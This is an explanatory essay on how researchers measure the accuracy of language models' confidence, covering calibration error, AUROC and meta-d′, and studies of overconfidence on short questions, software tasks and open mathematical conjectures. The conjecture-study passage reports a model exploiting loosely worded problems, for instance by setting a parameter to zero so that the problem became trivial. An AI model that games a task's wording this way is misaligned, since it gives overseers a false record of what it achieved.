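A score of 0.5 means that confidence contains no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. Model A gives both answers in every pair the same confidence, so it scores 0.5. Model B ranks all 21 pairs correctly and scores 1. If Model B had given 0.95 to one of its wrong answers, it would have ranked only 14 pairs correctly and scored 0.67.

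| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.11 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.115 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model B is more useful than model A to someone deciding which answers to check, even though model A is better calibrated. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes a similar pair of models and concludes that ECE "rewards the wrong model".

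Model B's advantage over model A depends on how people use its confidence numbers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and a user accepts only answers with more than 75% confidence. Model A's user accepts nothing and scores 0, while model B's user accepts the seven right answers and scores 7. If a wrong answer loses only one point, it makes sense to accept answers with more than 50% confidence. Both users then accept all ten answers and score 4, because model B gives 60% confidence even to its wrong answers. A user who had learned that model B's 60% answers are always wrong would reject them and still score 7.

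Poor calibration is therefore a problem mainly for people who use a model's confidence without adjusting it. A developer with enough graded examples can often correct it, for example by replacing each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right. This kind of correction could not improve model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

### Bias, sensitivity and efficiency

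Psychologists had already separated these two properties in people. Metacognition is thinking about your own thinking, such as judging whether you have remembered a name correctly. Fleming and Lau distinguish metacognitive bias, a tendency to give high or low confidence overall, from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell your right judgments from your wrong ones. A shy person might report low confidence in every answer and still have a good sense of which ones were right. Overconfidence corresponds to metacognitive bias, and discrimination corresponds to metacognitive sensitivity.

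*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* notes that people can choose to give higher or lower confidence ratings, so a measure of ability should not depend on that choice. The AUROC meets this requirement, since lowering all of model B's confidences by 0.1 leaves its AUROC at 1. Similarly, training a chatbot to sound more modest may change its bias without improving its sensitivity.

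However, the AUROC also depends on how well someone does the task. A person who guesses at random on a two-option test gets half the questions right by luck and cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, however good their insight. A more capable model can therefore have a higher AUROC just because the task is easier for it. Fleming and Lau use the term "metacognitive efficiency" for sensitivity relative to task performance.

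The usual measure of efficiency is the ratio meta-d′/d′, which applies to tasks with two options. The statistic d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the evidence for one option and the evidence for the other. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. The ratio is 1 if the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence is lost.

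In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied the ratio to three language models. In one task, the models had to tell whether someone had deleted the word "the" from a sentence. GPT-5 was much better at the task, with a d′ more than twice that of either of the other models. But the differences in efficiency were too uncertain to establish that GPT-5 had a practical advantage in judging its own answers, given its level of skill.

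Open questions do not fit this method, because they have no pair of options from which to calculate d′. Cacioli uses a measure from information theory instead:

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

The measure is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. Model A scores 0 and model B scores 1. Cacioli tested the measure on four small open-weight models, and it ranked them in the same order as the accuracy they gained by withholding their least confident answers, though four models is a small sample.

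### Where the confidence comes from

All these measures need a confidence for each answer, and researchers have several ways to get one. The first uses the probabilities that the model computes for its tokens. For an answer of L tokens, Cacioli averages their logarithms:

(1/L) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens).

Token probabilities measure how expected the wording was, which is related to but different from whether the answer is true. If a model writes "Paris" half of the time and "It's Paris" the other half, neither wording is more than 50% likely, though the model never names another city. Michael and colleagues note that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the letter C becomes very likely in the final answer, however doubtful the reasoning was. Many companies also do not release token probabilities.

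Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but it produces that number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number partly reflects how people write about confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the responses stayed near the top of the scale instead of spreading over the new range. A scale from 0 to 20 gave somewhat more informative answers than the 0 to 100 scale. Dai and Wang report this as a gain in meta-d′/d′, but they calculated d′ from the confidence ratings, a practice that Cacioli criticizes.

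Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, with stated confidence often slightly better. In the medical study described earlier, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The two results are compatible because the medical study compared discrimination, not calibration.

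A third way is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability it assigns to the token "True", which researchers call P(True). This tests whether the model can recognize a mistake, which may be easier than avoiding one. For example, a model might invent a book title but find it implausible when asked about it. However, the model judges the answer with the same knowledge that produced it, so a false belief can affect both the answer and the judgment.

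Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and use the share of answers that match the most common one as its confidence. If seven answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 70%. This measures how stable the answer is, so the stable model from the section on inconsistent errors would get 100% confidence on every question, including the 20% it always gets wrong.

Counting agreement is difficult when answers are whole sentences. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers that have the same meaning and calculating

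−Σ p_m log p_m,

where p_m is the share of answers with meaning m. Ten different wordings of one answer have an entropy of 0. If seven answers mean one thing, two another and one a third, the entropy is about 0.80 with natural logarithms. A high value suggests that the model is making things up as it goes, but a value of 0 does not rule out a mistake that it repeats every time. Entropy is not a probability, so researchers can calculate its AUROC directly but must convert it before they can measure calibration.

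Different methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. A model might repeat a false date in all ten attempts (100% agreement), state 90% confidence and still give "True" a probability of only 40%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing, so "the model's confidence" is unclear unless one knows how researchers measured it.

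### Confidence in an answer and confidence in solving the problem

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Its ideal confidence can reasonably be defined in two ways. For a particular answer, the ideal is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. For the question as a whole, the ideal is 60%, whatever the model answers on a given attempt.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the first target response calibration and the second capability calibration. They prove that the two are related by

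capability error = average response error − variance of correctness.

Capability error and response error are both Brier scores. Capability error compares the model's confidence with its success rate on each question, and response error compares it with the outcome of each attempt. The model answers the example question correctly 60% of the time. If it always gives 80% confidence, its capability error is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and its average response error is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. If it always gives 60%, its capability error is 0, but its average response error is still 0.24. That is the variance of the outcomes, 0.6 × 0.4, which comes from the randomness of the answers and which no estimate made before the attempt could remove.

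A doctor who already has a dose recommendation from a model needs to know whether that dose is correct, but an office deciding whether to give a model a task, or how many attempts to pay for, needs the model's success rate. If that rate is 60%, four independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Someone who judged the model's ability only by a failed first attempt would expect all four to fail.

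Yang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the chance that the small model Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem at least once in a given number of attempts. The first used perfect knowledge of a single attempt, and its mean squared error rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. The second used a probe, a simple formula that estimates the success rate from the model's internal activity before it answers. The probe's error fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same range.

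Their comparison of methods also shows how much of a bad score can come from bias. They asked models to estimate their chance of answering each question correctly. On a version of SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a capability error of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. They then used graded examples to adjust the confidences without reversing their order, a technique called isotonic regression, and the error fell to 0.027. The adjustment cannot add information about which questions the model can answer, so nearly all of the original error came from the stated confidences being at the wrong level.

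Measuring the success rate itself takes many attempts. An estimate from ten attempts at the example question has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Yang and colleagues used 100 attempts, which reduces the standard error to about five points.

### Bins and small samples

The choice of bins can hide poor calibration. Suppose a model gives five answers a confidence of 0.6, and all five are correct. It gives five more a confidence of 0.8, and only two are correct. With ten equal-width bins, its ECE is 0.4. With two bins that meet at 0.5, all ten answers fall into the upper bin, where the average confidence and the share of correct answers are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0.

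*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased results than bins of equal width. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which the share of right answers still rises from each bin to the next. However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of the ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the model.

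The number of bins does not always affect the conclusion. When *Beyond the Final Layer* recalculated its results with between 5 and 25 bins, calibration was substantially worse in other languages than in English every time.

Small samples make well-calibrated models look worse than they are. Suppose model A states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. On ten-question tests, it will get exactly seven right only 27% of the time, and its measured ECE will average 0.11 even though its true error is zero. With 1,000 answers, the average falls to about 0.01. It falls more slowly when the answers are spread over many bins. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the error of a binned estimate shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many answers.

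### Confidence crowded near 100%

A model that gives 100% confidence to every answer and gets 97% right has an ECE of 0.03. Its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify the 3% of answers that are wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can make the ECE deceptively low when accuracy is high. More capable models get more questions right, so their ECE can improve even if they are no better at recognizing their mistakes.

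Crowding also leaves most bins empty, so the last few determine the result. Michael and colleagues gave a confidence of exactly 100% its own bin, which keeps claims of certainty separate from claims of 95%. At high accuracy, the AUROC depends on a few wrong answers. If three of 100 answers are wrong, moving one of them from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by about 0.33.

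### Harder questions make any forecaster look overconfident

Suppose a model always gives 80% confidence. It is underconfident by 15 points on an easy test where it gets 95% right, but the same model is overconfident by 20 points on a hard test where it gets 60% right.

Few models are that rigid, but the pattern appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. Psychologists call it the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will tend to be too high where accuracy is unusually low and too low where accuracy is unusually high.

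To test for the effect, Michael and colleagues needed questions that differed only in difficulty. They told 11 models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to predict the person's age at death and say how likely the prediction was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables gave the true probability for each prediction. On average, the models were 34.2% confident of being within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. They were 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, but the true probability was 92.0%.

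An overconfidence score depends on how hard the test questions are as well as on the model. When a benchmark's makers remove questions that have become too easy, models will tend to look more overconfident on the new version. Comparing two models on the same questions does not fully solve this problem, because the questions are easier for the more capable model.

### Mistakes and choices in grading

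Faulty answer keys usually raise an accurate model's measured overconfidence along with its measured error rate.

Researchers must also decide how to treat questions that a model declines to answer. Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better. But many of the refusals in their test were about copyright, and for those the 25% did not reflect doubt about the answer.

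In Cacioli's study, grading errors substantially changed the result. The first two versions reported that ranking the four models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. Cacioli later found that the automatic grader often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. With corrected grades, the rank correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. The new grader's marks still differ from human graders' marks on some answers, and Cacioli describes the corrected values as better than the old ones but not final.

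## Whether more capable models know when they are right

On short questions that they can mostly answer, more capable models usually give more accurate confidence estimates than weaker ones. But on long tasks and unsolved problems, even leading models predict far higher success rates than they achieve.

### Larger models judged their own answers better

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. How well the models could judge their own knowledge depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

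The group measured the probability that a model gave to each lettered option in multiple-choice questions. The largest model was well calibrated, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. But when the group replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. The models were better at comparing options than at recognizing that all the other options were wrong.

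The group then had the models answer open questions and estimate the probability that each of their own answers was true, called P(True). The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and short programs. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size, even though larger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. The models needed a few graded examples first, though. Without them, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers.

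Another experiment measured models' confidence before they answered. The researchers had every model attempt each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict its success rate from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Outside trivia, the predictions were often badly calibrated and mostly too low.

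P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, changed sensibly with new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

A model could do well on such tests just by recognizing which questions are hard for everyone, not which ones it can answer itself. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size, A and B, trained on different text. On trivia questions that only A could answer, the average P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, was 46% for A and 41% for B. On questions that only B could answer, it was 48% for B and 41% for A. The predictions were therefore specific to each model, but only to a small degree.

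The study tested base models, not the assistants people use. It also counted an answer as correct if people accept it as true, so a model that shared a popular misconception could still appear to know when it was right.

### Fifteen models and one person

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested much newer models on 200 private questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations and the exact wording of well-known books. A fourth group was unanswerable for anyone who had not seen a particular thing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Fifteen models went through the questions three times and stated a probability of being right for each answer. One volunteer did the same once, with internet access and a minute per question. The table shows the volunteer and nine of the models.

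| | Right | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
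| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus beat Claude Sonnet at each release. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, but its score at high effort (0.121) was about the same as at standard effort. Contrary to the size trend, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano scored slightly better than the full GPT-5 did at low effort, though the differences are within the variation between runs.

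ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite is a small model, so this comparison mixes age with size. Among the Opus models, each new release improved on the last.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but its Brier score was slightly worse than that of Opus 4.6, by a difference too small to appear in the rounded scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a higher calibration error, and its Brier score depends more on its accuracy. Opus 4.6 scored about 44% better than it would have if it had always given its overall share of right answers as its confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 28% better.

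By the same calculation, the volunteer scored about 50% better, and so made the best use of confidence of the three. The two models had lower Brier scores than the volunteer, but only by 0.002, and their scores varied by more than that from run to run. One person is also a weak basis for comparing models with people in general.

More capable models can also be underconfident, as Opus 4.6 was on all four kinds of question. On the unanswerable questions, the best models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing right at random, but they were right more often than that. Perhaps some wrong options were easier to rule out than the models assumed.

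Michael and colleagues found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 were 88% confident on average but answered 79% of questions correctly. Most of the models were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension but overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%.

Results on the life-expectancy questions also suggest that reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more accurate without improving its answers much. The five reasoning models scored 54.2% on average and the six chat models 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. But the reasoning models' calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

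The reasoning models may also have differed in other ways, such as size and training. Nobody can know a stranger's age at death, so these questions test whether a model can estimate a known risk, which is easier than noticing a gap in its own knowledge.

### A misleading clue

A model's confidence is least useful when the same misleading clue produces both the answer and the confidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten exam answers about happiness to the ages and genders of their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hesitant, while the 45-year-old wanted season tickets to hockey games. Random guessing gets a third of the matches right.

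The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions that gave the models no information about the source of the texts. The correlations also include sessions that gave them some, such as a note that the texts came from a college biology final.

| Model | Right | Mean confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
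| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, confidence had no detectable relation to correctness. The other three models were more confident when they were wrong, so a user who checked only their low-confidence answers would have caught fewer errors than one who checked the same number at random.

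GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, whereas OpenAI's older GPT-4o was overconfident by about 60 points. The newer model also refused to guess in 15 sessions, while GPT-4o never refused. However, it was no better than GPT-4o at identifying mistakes. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, was even more overconfident than GPT-4o.

In three of the test conditions, Lee revealed the writers' ages after each session and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, although it had been the least accurate and most confident. A model's fluent explanation of a mistake is therefore poor evidence that the model could have recognized the mistake beforehand.

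The study shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. With only three texts, a negative correlation may mostly reflect a model's especially high confidence about one text it kept misreading. The signed originals are lost. The study also had no human comparison group, so people might do just as badly.

### Forecasts for open conjectures

Mathematicians who use models on unsolved problems need to know which problems are worth the effort. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could predict which problems it would solve. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. Half were little known and half were moderately well known. The model included only conjectures that it gave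 itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and it stated a probability for each.

Instances of the model worked on all 100 problems until September 1, using web search, computation and reviews by other instances. Each accepted solution has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The researchers excluded 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and the model had found two of those solutions while preparing the list. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. The researchers' wording of the last two left out conditions, and the model exploited the omissions. In one, it set a parameter to zero, which left an equation that ruled nothing out.

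Of the remaining 87 problems, the model solved nine (10.3%). Its average forecast was 61.7%, which amounts to about 54 expected solutions.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. The model often mistook a promising first step for a solution. Its 90% forecast was for a problem about minimal surfaces in higher dimensions. It reduced the problem to a set of inequalities but then couldn't prove them.

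The forecasts still seemed to contain some information about which problems the model would solve (AUROC 0.714). The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%), so its success rate was 3.3 times as high in the first group. A mathematician with limited time would apparently have done well to start with the problems the model rated highest.

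However, nine successes are too few to be sure of this. If the forecasts had been unrelated to success, four or more of the nine solved problems would still have landed among the 17 top-rated ones about 7% of the time. That calculation also treats the problems as independent, but five of the nine solved problems came from two groups of related ones. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. The study also doesn't report how much effort went into each problem, and extra work on the top-rated ones would have made the forecasts look better.

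The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, though the way the model chose the problems may have exaggerated it. A model's forecasts may be too high for some problems and too low for others, with the errors cancelling out over the whole field. If the model then picks only problems with high forecasts, it will pick many that it overrated. Choosing problems this way would not make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. The study doesn't show how accurate the model's forecasts below 50% would have been, and it tested only one model in one field.

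Some of the Lean proofs also assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet cover. If any of those assumptions were false, the model would have solved fewer than nine problems and its overconfidence would be greater.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost the opposite pattern in Lee's study, where its confidence was accurate on average but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. A test of a model's confidence on one kind of task may therefore be weak evidence about its confidence on another.

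### Agents that predict their own success

An agent that could predict its own success could decline a job it was likely to fail, or ask for help before it did any damage. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The more capable Llama and GPT models predicted no better than the less capable ones. The Claude models' predictions did improve with capability, but most Claude models were still worse at distinguishing the tasks than several Llama and GPT models.

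Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row and let it see the results of earlier ones. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the tasks were chosen so that a model could solve half of them on average. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that perfectly predicted its success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

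Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Every model kept predicting more than 50% success, even after repeated failures. The models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious, since they barely improved at telling which tasks they could solve. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so the poor results came mostly from the forecasts. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

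Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast their chance of success after each step of 499 software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though working on a task should give a model information about whether it is going well. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although they had done better on the life-expectancy questions.

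*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One instance of a model wrote the code, and other instances of the same model estimated the chance that it would work. Some did so before the work began, and others after reading the finished code. Both groups could read files but not run tests.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code |
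|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Instances that had read the code were, if anything, worse at telling successes from failures than instances that had seen only the task. The difference was not statistically significant for any one model, so it could be chance, but it went the same way for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that instances pay less attention to how hard a task is when they see plausible code. In one case, an instance estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the right internal name for a browser setting would be hard to find. Another instance estimated 82% after reading the code, which looked sound but failed.

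Doubt in the middle of a task did not predict failure either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

Telling the reviewing instances to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. For the other two models, the estimates fell further when the code was bad, though again the difference was not statistically significant. A standard statistical adjustment reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01, but the adjusted estimates would still be of little help in deciding which code to check.

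Smaller models may be even more overconfident about long tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while two models with about nine billion parameters each overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark, every model lowered its forecast, but its overestimate still grew by two or three points.

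Some of agents' apparent foresight may also just reflect how many steps they have taken. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that successful and failed attempts differ in length, so a score that only counts the steps so far can appear to predict the outcome. In a test on 64 simulated tasks, a small agent's confidence over all steps had an AUROC of 0.78, but before the first step, when there was nothing to count, its confidence was exactly 50% for every task.

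### Familiar questions and the edge of ability

Across these studies, success rates vary far more than confidence does. The table compares the two for tasks from four of them.

| Task | Model | Mean confidence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching texts to writers | Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% |
| Six sets of short questions | Average of 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| Matching texts to writers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% |
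| Software tasks | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Software tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Software tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The success rates range from 10% to 94%, but average confidence stays between 61% and 88%. This is the hard-easy effect described in the previous section, and it accounts for much of the difference between short questions and long tasks. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and prompts, and the conjecture study excluded forecasts below 50%. But it suggests that a model that looks well calibrated on an old benchmark could be badly overconfident about harder work.

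The hard-easy effect describes the pattern but doesn't explain why confidence changes so little with difficulty. One possible reason is that hard tasks often look like familiar ones. The question about the kiosk in Madrid is obviously unanswerable for a model with no record of it, and the best models labeled their answers as guesses. But a software bug or a conjecture may resemble many problems a model has solved, and the obstacle may appear only after hours of work. The failed reductions in the conjecture study and the plausible but faulty code are consistent with this explanation.

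This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies varied familiarity while holding the success rate constant. Unfamiliar tasks also don't always cause overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues' models were mostly underconfident on kinds of task missing from their P(IK) training.

Another possible reason is a lack of quick feedback. A model can learn how often it tends to be right from millions of questions with known answers, but an open conjecture has no known answer. However, agents are also overconfident about software, even though developers can test code automatically during training. In the contract experiment, immediate feedback made some models more cautious but hardly improved their choice of tasks. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because feedback within one conversation is much weaker than feedback throughout training. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study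 could not run the code they judged. Comparing them with reviewers that could run it would show how much this quick check reduces their overconfidence.

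## How training changes a model's stated confidence

Developers can train a model to give right answers without training it to report doubt. Predicting text pushes a model's probabilities toward calibration, but later training often rewards only the answer, so confidence can stay high no matter how often the model is wrong. Several newer methods also train the confidence, but they work best on questions like those in the training data.

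### Predicting text favors honest probabilities

In pretraining, a model's loss on each prediction is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the model minimizes its average loss by giving each token the probability with which it occurs. Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30% of the time. With natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.61 for a model that gives "tea" a probability of 70%, 0.69 for one that gives it 50% and 1.39 for one that gives it 99%.

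*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) notes that minimizing this loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies in the data. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, uses the same loss, so it should have the same effect.

However, the model is calibrated to its training text, including the text's mistakes, rather than to what is true. This calibration also applies to token probabilities and not to stated confidence, because nothing in the training loss connects a written "90% sure" to how often the model's own answers are right.

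OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) included a well-known early comparison of calibration plots from before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its share of right answers, while the finished model's matched less well. The plots cover only the beginning and end of post-training, so they don't show which part of it made calibration worse.

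### A reward for right answers only

Suppose a model can give answer A, which has a 60% chance of being right, or answer B, which has a 40% chance. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives A with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q is 1. A model that gave A 60% of the time would be right 52% of the time, while one that always gives A is right 60% of the time. Training therefore makes the model more accurate, but its token probability for A is now 100% when the chance of being right is 60%.

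Xie and colleagues attribute overconfidence to repeated updates, which keep moving probability toward any answer with even a slight advantage until the model is almost certain to give it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. Xie and colleagues argue that DPO has a similar effect because it widens the gap between the two answers regardless of how often each occurs.

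The same reward gives the model no reason to state any doubt. If it gives answer A, it earns 0.6 on average whether it states 60% or 100% confidence. Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks for grading answers in a similar way. Human feedback could make matters worse, since raters who prefer answers that sound sure would reward a statement of 100% more than one of 60%. But it may not affect stated confidence and token probabilities equally. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Tian and colleagues, who found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with human feedback.

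### Better scores without better judgment

To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on the same data with different methods. One was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They measured confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability of the chosen option relative to the others, and on open questions as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model judged its own answer. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

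| Further training | Right | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell with both methods. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, and GRPO's calibration error did fall by about as much (2.8 percentage points) as its accuracy rose. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment did not start from a model whose confidence was unaffected by it. The experiment is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair confidence than that reinforcement learning harms it.

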